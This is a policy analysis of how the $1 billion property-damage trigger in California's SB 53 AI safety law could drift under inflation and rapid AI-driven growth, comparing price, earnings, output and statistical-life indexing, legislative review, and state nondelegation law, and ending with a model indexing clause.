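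In a milder scenario, real output grows by 18% a year for ten years, and the average price of everything the economy produces stays flat. Consumer prices fall by 1% a year, median earnings fall by 3% and construction costs rise by 5%.

| Index | Change over ten years | $1 billion becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.00 billion |
| Median earnings | −26% | $737 million |
| Consumer prices | −10% | $904 million |
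| Construction costs | +63% | $1.63 billion |
| Nominal output | +423% | $5.23 billion |

The highest adjusted amount is seven times the lowest. Two of the indexes would lower the threshold, so a law with an inflation clause tied to either one would cover more incidents than a law without a clause, even though the legislature presumably added the clause to prevent that. A drafter could avoid this by barring decreases, but then the threshold would stay at $1 billion while output grew fivefold.

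Falling consumer prices are not the most likely outcome, because the Federal Reserve aims for inflation of about 2% and would try to prevent a long decline. If it succeeded, the price-indexed threshold would rise to $1.22 billion, still less than a quarter of the threshold tied to output. Consumer prices would then follow the Federal Reserve's target more than the state of the economy, so they would be nearly useless for tracking how large a loss is for society.

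Median earnings could mislead in either direction. The official figure covers only full-time workers. If AI eliminated low-paid jobs first, the median among the remaining workers could rise, much as it did in 2020, while millions of people had no wages. In the rapid scenario, economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the share of adults in the labor force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

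Output is also hard to measure. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes research by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson on what they call the productivity J-curve. When companies adopt a major new technology, they first spend heavily on reorganizing work and training staff. National statistics miss much of this investment, so measured productivity looks weak at first and improves later. A threshold tied to GDP could therefore lag in the early years of an AI boom and then rise quickly.

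### The value of a life when income multiplies

The VSL rises with income, so fast growth also changes what fifty lives are worth in dollars. Income would increase tenfold in about 24 years at 10% growth per person, or in less than nine years at 30%. The effect on the VSL depends on its income elasticity (ε):

New VSL = $14.2 million × 10^ε

| Income elasticity (ε) | VSL after a tenfold rise in income | Fifty lives | Lives equivalent to $1 billion |
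|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $45 million | $2.2 billion | 22 |
| 1 | $142 million | $7.1 billion | 7 |
| 2 | $1.42 billion | $71 billion | Less than one |

The income elasticity determines how much agencies raise the value they place on preventing one expected death as incomes grow. The choice of elasticity has made little difference while real earnings have grown slowly. If incomes rose tenfold, that value would be more than 30 times as high with an elasticity of 2 as with an elasticity of 0.5. At an elasticity of 2, agencies would value preventing one expected death at more than $1 billion in 2025 dollars, which exceeds SB 53's dollar threshold.

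Economic theory gives a reason to expect an elasticity above 1. Let c be what a person will consume over the rest of their life, and u(c) the satisfaction, or utility, they get from it, with death counted as zero. If s is the chance of surviving, expected utility is s × u(c). A small improvement in survival, ds, is worth u(c) × ds to this person. Giving up a small amount of consumption, dc, costs s × u′(c) × dc, where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar. The most the person would pay makes the two equal:

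u(c) × ds = s × u′(c) × dc

The VSL is the payment per unit of survival, dc / ds. When s is close to 1, this gives:

VSL = u(c) / u′(c)

Getting richer raises the top of this fraction, because life becomes more enjoyable. It lowers the bottom, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Taking the percentage change of both parts gives the elasticity:

ε = γ + c / VSL

Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value. If γ is 1, a person who consumes 1% more gets about 1% less utility from an extra dollar, and if γ is 2, about 2% less. The term c / VSL is positive for anyone who prefers living to dying, so the elasticity is always higher than γ. Economic models often use values of γ between 1 and 2, which make the elasticity greater than 1.

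For someone who will consume $50,000 a year for 40 more years, or $2 million in total, and whose VSL is $14.2 million, c / VSL is 0.14. The elasticity is therefore 1.14 if γ is 1 and 2.14 if γ is 2. The c / VSL term shrinks as the person gets richer. Allowing for that and holding γ constant, a tenfold rise in consumption raises the VSL to about $188 million if γ is 1 and to about $1.6 billion if γ is 2.

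If γ is constant and below 1, the elasticity moves toward 1 as consumption grows. An elasticity of 0.5, close to some estimates for the United States today, would then probably not last through a tenfold rise in income, so $45 million is probably too low. The high values are less certain than the mathematics makes them look, because they assume that γ stays the same at incomes no typical person has had, and the available studies compare people whose incomes differ by much less.

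The same ratio affects how much danger people should accept in exchange for AI-driven growth, a trade-off that Charles Jones analyzed in 2024. In the example above, a person would accept up to about a 24% risk of immediate death for ten times the consumption if γ is 1, but only about 11% if γ is 2. When γ is higher, the value of extra consumption falls faster, so even enormous growth adds little to a life that is already comfortable.

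The calculation also depends on whose income grows. The Department of Transportation (DOT) ties its VSL to median earnings. In the scenario where median earnings fall by 3% a year while output grows by 18% a year, DOT's formula would lower its VSL from $14.2 million to $10.5 million over ten years. Fifty lives would then be valued at $524 million, about half of SB 53's trigger. If the formula used average income per person instead, with a constant population and an elasticity of 1, the VSL would rise to $74 million and fifty lives would be valued at $3.7 billion. If the government distributed the gains as cash payments, people could afford to pay much more for safety, but DOT's VSL would not reflect this because its formula counts only wages.

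## Updating by formula or by legislation

A state legislature can address threshold drift through a formula, an agency or its own future votes. The table compares these options with leaving the dollar trigger fixed and with a proposal to tie it to the value of a statistical life (VSL). The last column shows the trigger after ten years if prices rise by 2.5% a year, real output by 2% and median earnings by 3.5%.

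| Treatment | What it holds constant | Who decides | Earlier case | $1 billion after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it fixed | The number in the text | Nobody, unless the legislature amends the law | Gas pipeline trigger, 1984 to 2021 | $1.00 billion |
| Index it to prices | Purchasing power | The legislature, once | SB 1047; gas pipeline trigger since 2021 | $1.28 billion |
| Index it to earnings | Size relative to a typical full-time worker's pay | The legislature, once | Department of Transportation's (DOT) VSL | $1.41 billion |
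| Index it to output | Size relative to the economy | The legislature, once | Merger thresholds | $1.56 billion |
| Let an agency change it by rule | Whatever the legislature tells the agency to preserve | Agency officials | FEMA's disaster indicator | Depends on the agency |
| Vote on scheduled recommendations | Nothing automatically | The legislature, each time | Reports on federal fines under the 1990 act | Depends on the votes |
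| Set it at 50 × VSL | Equal value of the two triggers, if every casualty is a death | The agency that publishes the VSL | DOT's VSL, though no threshold uses it | $1.00 billion, up from $710 million today |

Updating methods that depend on a later decision have a poor record. The pipeline agency PHMSA waited until 2021 to raise its gas trigger, and FEMA has repeatedly tried and failed to correct its indicator. Congress did not order increases in federal fines until six years after it first required reports on them. Formulas can fail too, as happened when the 2026 adjustment of federal fines was cancelled.

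### Fifty times the value of a statistical life

Tying the dollar trigger to the VSL would keep the two triggers in step:

Dollar trigger = casualty trigger × VSL = 50 × $14.2 million = $710 million

The dollar amount would change whenever the legislature changed the number of people. If this formula had applied when California lowered SB 53's casualty trigger from 100 people to 50, the dollar trigger would have fallen from $1.42 billion to $710 million, and the implied exchange rate would have stayed at $14.2 million per person instead of doubling.

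Adopting the formula today would cut the dollar trigger by 29% and immediately widen the law. A legislature that wanted to stay near $1 billion could use a multiple of 70, which gives $994 million, but this would move the two triggers further from equal value. They aren't really equal even at a multiple of 50, because serious injuries also count toward the 50.

The law would also have to specify which agency's value of a statistical life to use. Fifty lives come to $710 million at DOT's value, $705 million at the Department of Health and Human Services' central value, and about $590 million at the Environmental Protection Agency's default value adjusted for inflation.

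DOT's VSL follows median earnings, so a trigger tied to it would behave like one indexed to earnings until officials revised the research behind the VSL. A revision could move the trigger abruptly, as DOT's 2013 guidance would have done by raising a 50-person trigger from $310 million to $455 million in one step. DOT officials choose the VSL for analyzing transportation rules, so they would be changing a state's AI law without considering AI. The VSL is better suited to checking the dollar trigger during a review than to setting it every year.

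### The case for a formula

The political scientist Jacob Hacker developed the idea of policy drift in 2004 in research on the American welfare state. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) describe it as a change in a policy's results because nobody updates its rules as circumstances change. They stress that inaction "does not preserve the status quo", and one of their examples is a minimum wage that loses value because the law doesn't index it.

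Drift can make a policy broader or narrower. Galvin and Hacker count welfare and disability insurance as cases of expansion, and labor law and health care as cases of contraction. SB 53 drifts in both directions because its damage trigger and maximum fine are fixed in dollars. Inflation broadens the law by lowering the real amount of damage needed to meet the trigger, and weakens it by reducing the real value of the fine.

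That gives AI companies reason to ask for a higher damage trigger and to oppose a higher fine. Galvin and Hacker point out that people who benefit from drift can often block an update without attracting attention. Voters rarely demand one, because someone would first have to explain what an updated policy would have achieved. A single formula covering both amounts would make it harder for companies to get only the update they want.

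Drift can also happen without opposition. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, attributes much of it to the limited number of subjects Congress can deal with at once. Bills also need approval from both houses and the president, and negotiations can fail even when a deal would suit both sides. As a result, Congress tends to leave a policy alone for years and then change it a lot. From 1947 to 2015, about 45% of yearly changes in federal budget categories were at least 10% in either direction, after inflation.

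This evidence applies only partly to California and New York, which don't have the US Senate's 60-vote requirement for most bills. California enacted SB 53 a year after the veto of SB 1047, and New York amended the RAISE Act within a year of passing it. But both states acted while AI safety was a prominent issue. An inflation correction to a ten-year-old statute would have to compete with more urgent bills for legislators' time.

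A formula would also avoid large corrections. At 2.5% inflation, yearly adjustments would raise the trigger by about $25 million in the first year, while a legislature that waited ten years would have to raise it by $280 million at once. The larger increase would look like deregulation, although it would only restore the trigger's original purchasing power. Kamin considers automatic adjustments the most predictable response to drift, because nobody has discretion over them and each step is usually small. A company planning to release a model in three years could estimate the future threshold from inflation forecasts.

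*Automatic Government* (Weaver 1988) examines why politicians accept indexing. By the late 1980s, more than a third of the federal budget went to programs with automatic inflation adjustments. This was puzzling because without indexing, members of Congress could vote to increase benefits before each election and take credit for it. Weaver studied Social Security, food stamps, congressional pay, dairy price supports, the minimum wage and income tax brackets, and concluded that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit.

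Legislators who raise a catastrophe threshold can expect little credit and possibly a good deal of blame. Few voters would thank them for raising it from $1 billion to $1.04 billion. If an AI-enabled attack then caused $1.02 billion in damage and the company had no duty to report it, opponents would point to the vote. Weaver's reasoning suggests that legislators would prefer one vote on a formula to a vote every few years, and that without a formula they will usually put off the vote.

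Weaver found that the effects of indexing varied widely between programs, so its success with pensions doesn't guarantee success with a damage threshold. Béland, Dinan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Policy Responses to Rising Inflation in Canada and the United States*, concluded that indexing is not necessarily a "silver bullet" against drift. They note that unindexed benefits can keep their value during high inflation, but only if there is broad political agreement to raise them.

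### The case for a vote

A dollar trigger reflects a judgment about how much property loss should count as a catastrophe alongside fifty deaths or serious injuries. Elected representatives should make that judgment, which can't be derived from a monthly survey of consumer prices.

Supporters of a formula can reply that the legislature has already made the judgment, and that a fixed sum will have different effects from the ones legislators voted for if inflation differs from what they expected. Kamin makes this point against people who defend fixed amounts as the cautious choice. The argument is persuasive against fixed amounts, but it doesn't settle which index to use. With the growth rates in the table, a trigger indexed to output would be 22% higher after ten years than one indexed to prices, and choosing between them is itself a value judgment.

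Another objection is that a formula locks in the first figure, however poorly the legislature chose it. Kamin replies that every option affects future legislators, including a fixed amount, which locks in drift. A later majority can also repeal an index by the same process that created it. With an index in place, though, legislators may never ask whether $1 billion was right. Galvin and Hacker argue that pressure to update a policy grows as it moves further from its original purpose, and an index relieves that pressure. DOT's first VSL rose with inflation for years before officials admitted that the amount was seriously out of date.

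The strongest reason to update thresholds by legislation is that lawmakers will learn more about AI risks, and a formula can't take account of what they learn. As Kamin explains in discussing carbon prices, a law can raise a carbon tax automatically if emissions exceed a target, but it can't automatically account for new research on how much the planet warms for a given amount of carbon. Suppose the first serious AI incidents showed that attacks causing $200 million in damage often led to much larger ones. Lawmakers might then want to set the trigger at $200 million, a change no price index would produce.

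From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly anonymized summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, according to the text in AGORA. These summaries will provide some evidence for deciding whether to change the law's $1 billion trigger for property losses. They will include few losses below that amount, though, so they will be more useful for judging whether the trigger is too low than whether it is too high.

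When an inflation correction depends on a vote, other political disputes can block it, as happened with judges' salaries in New York. Judges' pay remained at the level set by a 1998 law while inflation eroded it. Governors proposed raises several times between 2006 and 2009, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Delgado v State of New York* (2022). The bills failed because they didn't also raise legislators' pay, or because legislators wouldn't pass the campaign finance and ethics reforms that the governor wanted in return. The court eventually ruled that tying judges' pay to these other disputes was unconstitutional.

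AI companies have no comparable constitutional protection against a threshold that shrinks in real terms. Legislators could, for example, agree to raise a damage trigger only in exchange for higher fines. That bargain might improve the law, but it could also delay a simple inflation correction for years.

In 2010 New York created a commission to recommend judges' salaries, and its recommendations would become law unless the legislature rejected them. In 2018 the legislature used a similar procedure for its own members, and a committee raised their base pay from $79,500 to $110,000 without a separate vote on the amount. This fits Weaver's account of blame avoidance, and it suggests that recommendations are more likely to succeed if they take effect automatically.

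Kamin calls provisions that prompt a legislature to act "alarm bells". A soft alarm only provides information. SB 53's yearly review is an example, though it would need an amendment to cover the damage figure. A loud alarm creates an unwelcome result if nobody acts, such as a law expiring. Expiration would be a bad choice here because, if legislators let the damage trigger expire, a cyberattack that destroyed $20 billion in property without injuring anyone would no longer count as a catastrophe.

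The two approaches are compatible. The legislature can choose the amount and reconsider it when there is new evidence, while a formula preserves the amount's purchasing power between votes.

### Two arguments for leaving the figure alone

Some people might welcome the drift, arguing that the law should cover smaller incidents as AI spreads and that a falling real threshold achieves this without another political fight. Others might argue that slow drift doesn't matter because $1 billion only marks an order of magnitude. These arguments conflict, because the drift can usefully widen the law only if it is large enough to matter.

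The table shows results for both, assuming 2.5% inflation and damage that grows as fast as output. The estimates of extra incidents use the pattern in the Government Accountability Office's (GAO) disaster aid study. The last column shows when the threshold's value relative to the economy falls below $316 million, making it closer, as a ratio, to $100 million than to $1 billion.

| Real growth per year | Extra incidents above the trigger after ten years | Years until the order of magnitude changes |
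|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 33% | 27 |
| 3.5% | 49% | 19 |
| 5.3% | 68% | 15 |
| 10% | 125% | 10 |
| 30% | About 600% | 4 |

The argument for a wider law is weak at ordinary growth rates, because an increase of a third to a half over ten years is small if AI use multiplies in that time. The argument is strongest when growth is about 5% to 10% a year, provided AI causes the growth, because the law would then widen roughly as AI became more important. At 30% growth, many of the extra reports would cover losses that were small relative to the economy.

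Inflation can also widen the law's coverage when AI has hardly spread. Ten years of 10% inflation with no real growth would reduce the threshold's relative value to $386 million. At any growth rate, this decline widens coverage only for property losses. A legislature that wants broader coverage could lower the dollar amount to, say, $600 million, index it, and consider lowering the casualty trigger too.

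The order-of-magnitude argument holds for about 20 to 30 years at growth of 1.8% to 3.5%, about ten years at 10%, and four years at 30%. If damage rises only with prices, the argument holds for 47 years at 2.5% inflation.

Even at low growth, this argument suits risk assessment better than reporting, because risk estimates are rough anyway, while a small difference in damage can decide whether a report is due.

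Kamin acknowledges that changing a law has fixed costs, which can outweigh the benefit of a small correction. An index would add little to these costs in California, because SB 53 already requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and they would only have to look up the new amount.

### What California and New York allow

Legislatures generally can't delegate their power to make law. The leading California case on formulas concerns firefighters in Alhambra, a city next to Los Angeles. Residents proposed an ordinance requiring Alhambra to pay its firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. The city council refused to put the ordinance to a vote, arguing that it would let officials elsewhere set Alhambra's wages.

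The Supreme Court of California rejected that argument in *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), over a dissent by Justice Burke. The majority held that parity with Los Angeles was the important policy decision, which Alhambra's council or voters would make, and that calculating each year's pay would only carry it out. The court added that a law could tie pay to the cost of living if it named a body that could be expected to measure it properly, such as the US Department of Labor. It also found a safeguard against abuse in Los Angeles' own interest in not overpaying its firefighters.

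A price-indexed damage trigger fits this reasoning well. The legislature would decide to preserve the purchasing power of $1 billion, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would supply a number it already publishes for other purposes. The fit is less certain for a trigger tied to the value of a statistical life (VSL). A court could treat parity between dollars and lives as the legislature's policy, but the Department of Transportation has much more discretion in setting the VSL than the Bureau has in measuring prices.

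California could also let an agency set the amount, if the law gave it a clear goal and safeguards. The law could, for example, tell the agency to preserve the trigger's 2025 purchasing power, leaving it few policy decisions. A law that let the agency choose any amount it considered appropriate would be much more vulnerable in court, because the agency would be deciding what counts as a catastrophe.

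New York has a similar test. The legislature may give an agency or commission discretion if it limits the scope of that discretion and provides standards for using it. In *Delgado*, taxpayers and a member of the State Assembly challenged the 2018 pay committee. The New York Court of Appeals upheld it because the committee had a narrow task and a list of eight factors to consider, and the legislature had time to reject the figures before they took effect. The legislature had only about three weeks to do so, since the report was due on December 10 and the new pay began on January 1.

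*Delgado* supports a procedure in which an agency's proposed damage amount takes effect unless the legislature rejects it. The precedent is not very secure, because the court was "extremely divided" (Sanders 2022, *New York Nondelegation*). The opinion also concerned a temporary committee on salaries, whereas a damage trigger affects companies' legal duties and would need adjusting indefinitely. A formula that leaves no discretion would be safer.

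New York's constitution also bars a new act from applying an existing law without inserting that law's text (Article III, section 16, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Existing law not to be made applicable by reference*). The RAISE Act therefore probably couldn't adopt "the amount in California's SB 53, as amended", although that would keep the two states' amounts aligned.

The restriction probably doesn't apply to a price index, which is a statistic, not a law. But the law on outside documents that change is somewhat unsettled. *Town of Islip v. Cuomo* concerned a New York statute that used groundwater zones from a separate plan. The court found that the usual concerns about incorporation by reference did not apply, but treated the automatic adoption of a revised plan as a separate question. New York could reduce the risk by writing the whole formula, including the starting index,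 into the act.

### A model clause

This clause for SB 53 combines a price index with a legislative review if the economy grows much faster than prices:

1. The damage amount is $1 billion in September 2025 prices. It applies in both definitions of catastrophic risk.
2. Each year, the Department of Technology shall multiply $1 billion by the latest September CPI-U (US city average, all items, not seasonally adjusted) and divide the result by 324.800, the index for September 2025.
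3. If the US Department of Labor has not published the September index by November 1, the Department of Technology shall use the latest month available. If the Department of Labor replaces or rescales the index, the Department of Technology shall use the official replacement or conversion. If there is none, the amount stays the same until the legislature chooses another index.
4. The Department of Technology shall round the result to the nearest $10 million. The amount shall not fall below the previous year's amount.
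5. The Department of Technology shall publish the amount by November 15. It takes effect on January 1, even if the department publishes it late. The amount in force when an incident begins applies to that incident.
6. When nominal GDP has grown at least 25% more than the CPI-U since 2025, the Department of Technology shall recommend to the legislature within 90 days whether to keep or change the damage amount and the number of people. It shall do so again each time the gap grows by another 25%. Yearly price adjustments continue during the review.

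SB 53 became law in September 2025, and choosing that month avoids the missing October figure. It also means a legislature adopting the clause later would automatically make up for inflation since enactment. The calculation for January 2027 would use September 2026 prices, which were 3.7% higher, and give a threshold of $1.04 billion.

The clause ties the threshold to prices because the simplest reading of what the legislature approved is an amount of purchasing power. An output index would raise the threshold faster and gradually exempt incidents that the original amount would have covered. The CPI-U is also more practical than GDP or its deflator because the Bureau of Labor Statistics rarely revises the seasonally unadjusted index, whereas GDP estimates change several times. A revision could move an incident across the threshold months after it happened. Because the CPI-U is national, New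 York could adopt the same formula.

If September's figure were missing, August's would usually be close enough. At 3% annual inflation, using August's would make the trigger about 0.25% too low, and the next adjustment would correct the error because every calculation starts from the original $1 billion. California's SB 1047 had a similar fallback, which would have kept its original computing thresholds in force if the responsible agency had not adopted new ones in time.

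Rounding to the nearest $10 million changes the amount by at most $5 million, or 0.5%. SB 1047 would have rounded to the nearest $100, which is more precise than any damage estimate. Because the clause rounds the total instead of the increase, small increases can't be rounded away year after year, as they were with federal fines.

A rule against decreases would leave the trigger slightly too high after a year of falling prices, by about $10 million if prices fell 1%. The benefit is that the trigger wouldn't fall if AI made consumer goods cheaper while output grew quickly, the case in which prices and output diverge most.

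The November date leaves time to use September prices and gives companies about six weeks before the new amount applies. SB 53 already directs the Department of Technology to prefer definitions that companies can apply in advance and outsiders can verify, and a published amount meets both criteria. The rule for incidents that continue into a new year prevents disputes over which year's amount applies.

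The review condition compares growth in nominal output with growth in prices:

(GDPₜ / GDP₂₀₂₅) / (CPIₜ / CPI₂₀₂₅) ≥ 1.25

If GDP prices rise as fast as consumer prices, this would happen after about 12 years of 1.8% real growth, a little over four years at 5.3%, just over two years at 10%, or less than a year at 30%. A cumulative gap is a better signal than one year's growth rate, because output can rebound after a recession. In 2021 US real output grew by about 6% as the economy recovered from the pandemic, which would have set off a 5% annual trigger for reasons unrelated to AI.

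The legislature could ignore the recommendation, since one legislature can't force a later one to vote. California could instead make the recommended amount take effect unless legislators rejected it, as New York did with official salaries. But a review prompted by rapid growth would involve deciding what should count as a catastrophe in a much richer economy, and legislators should vote on that decision.
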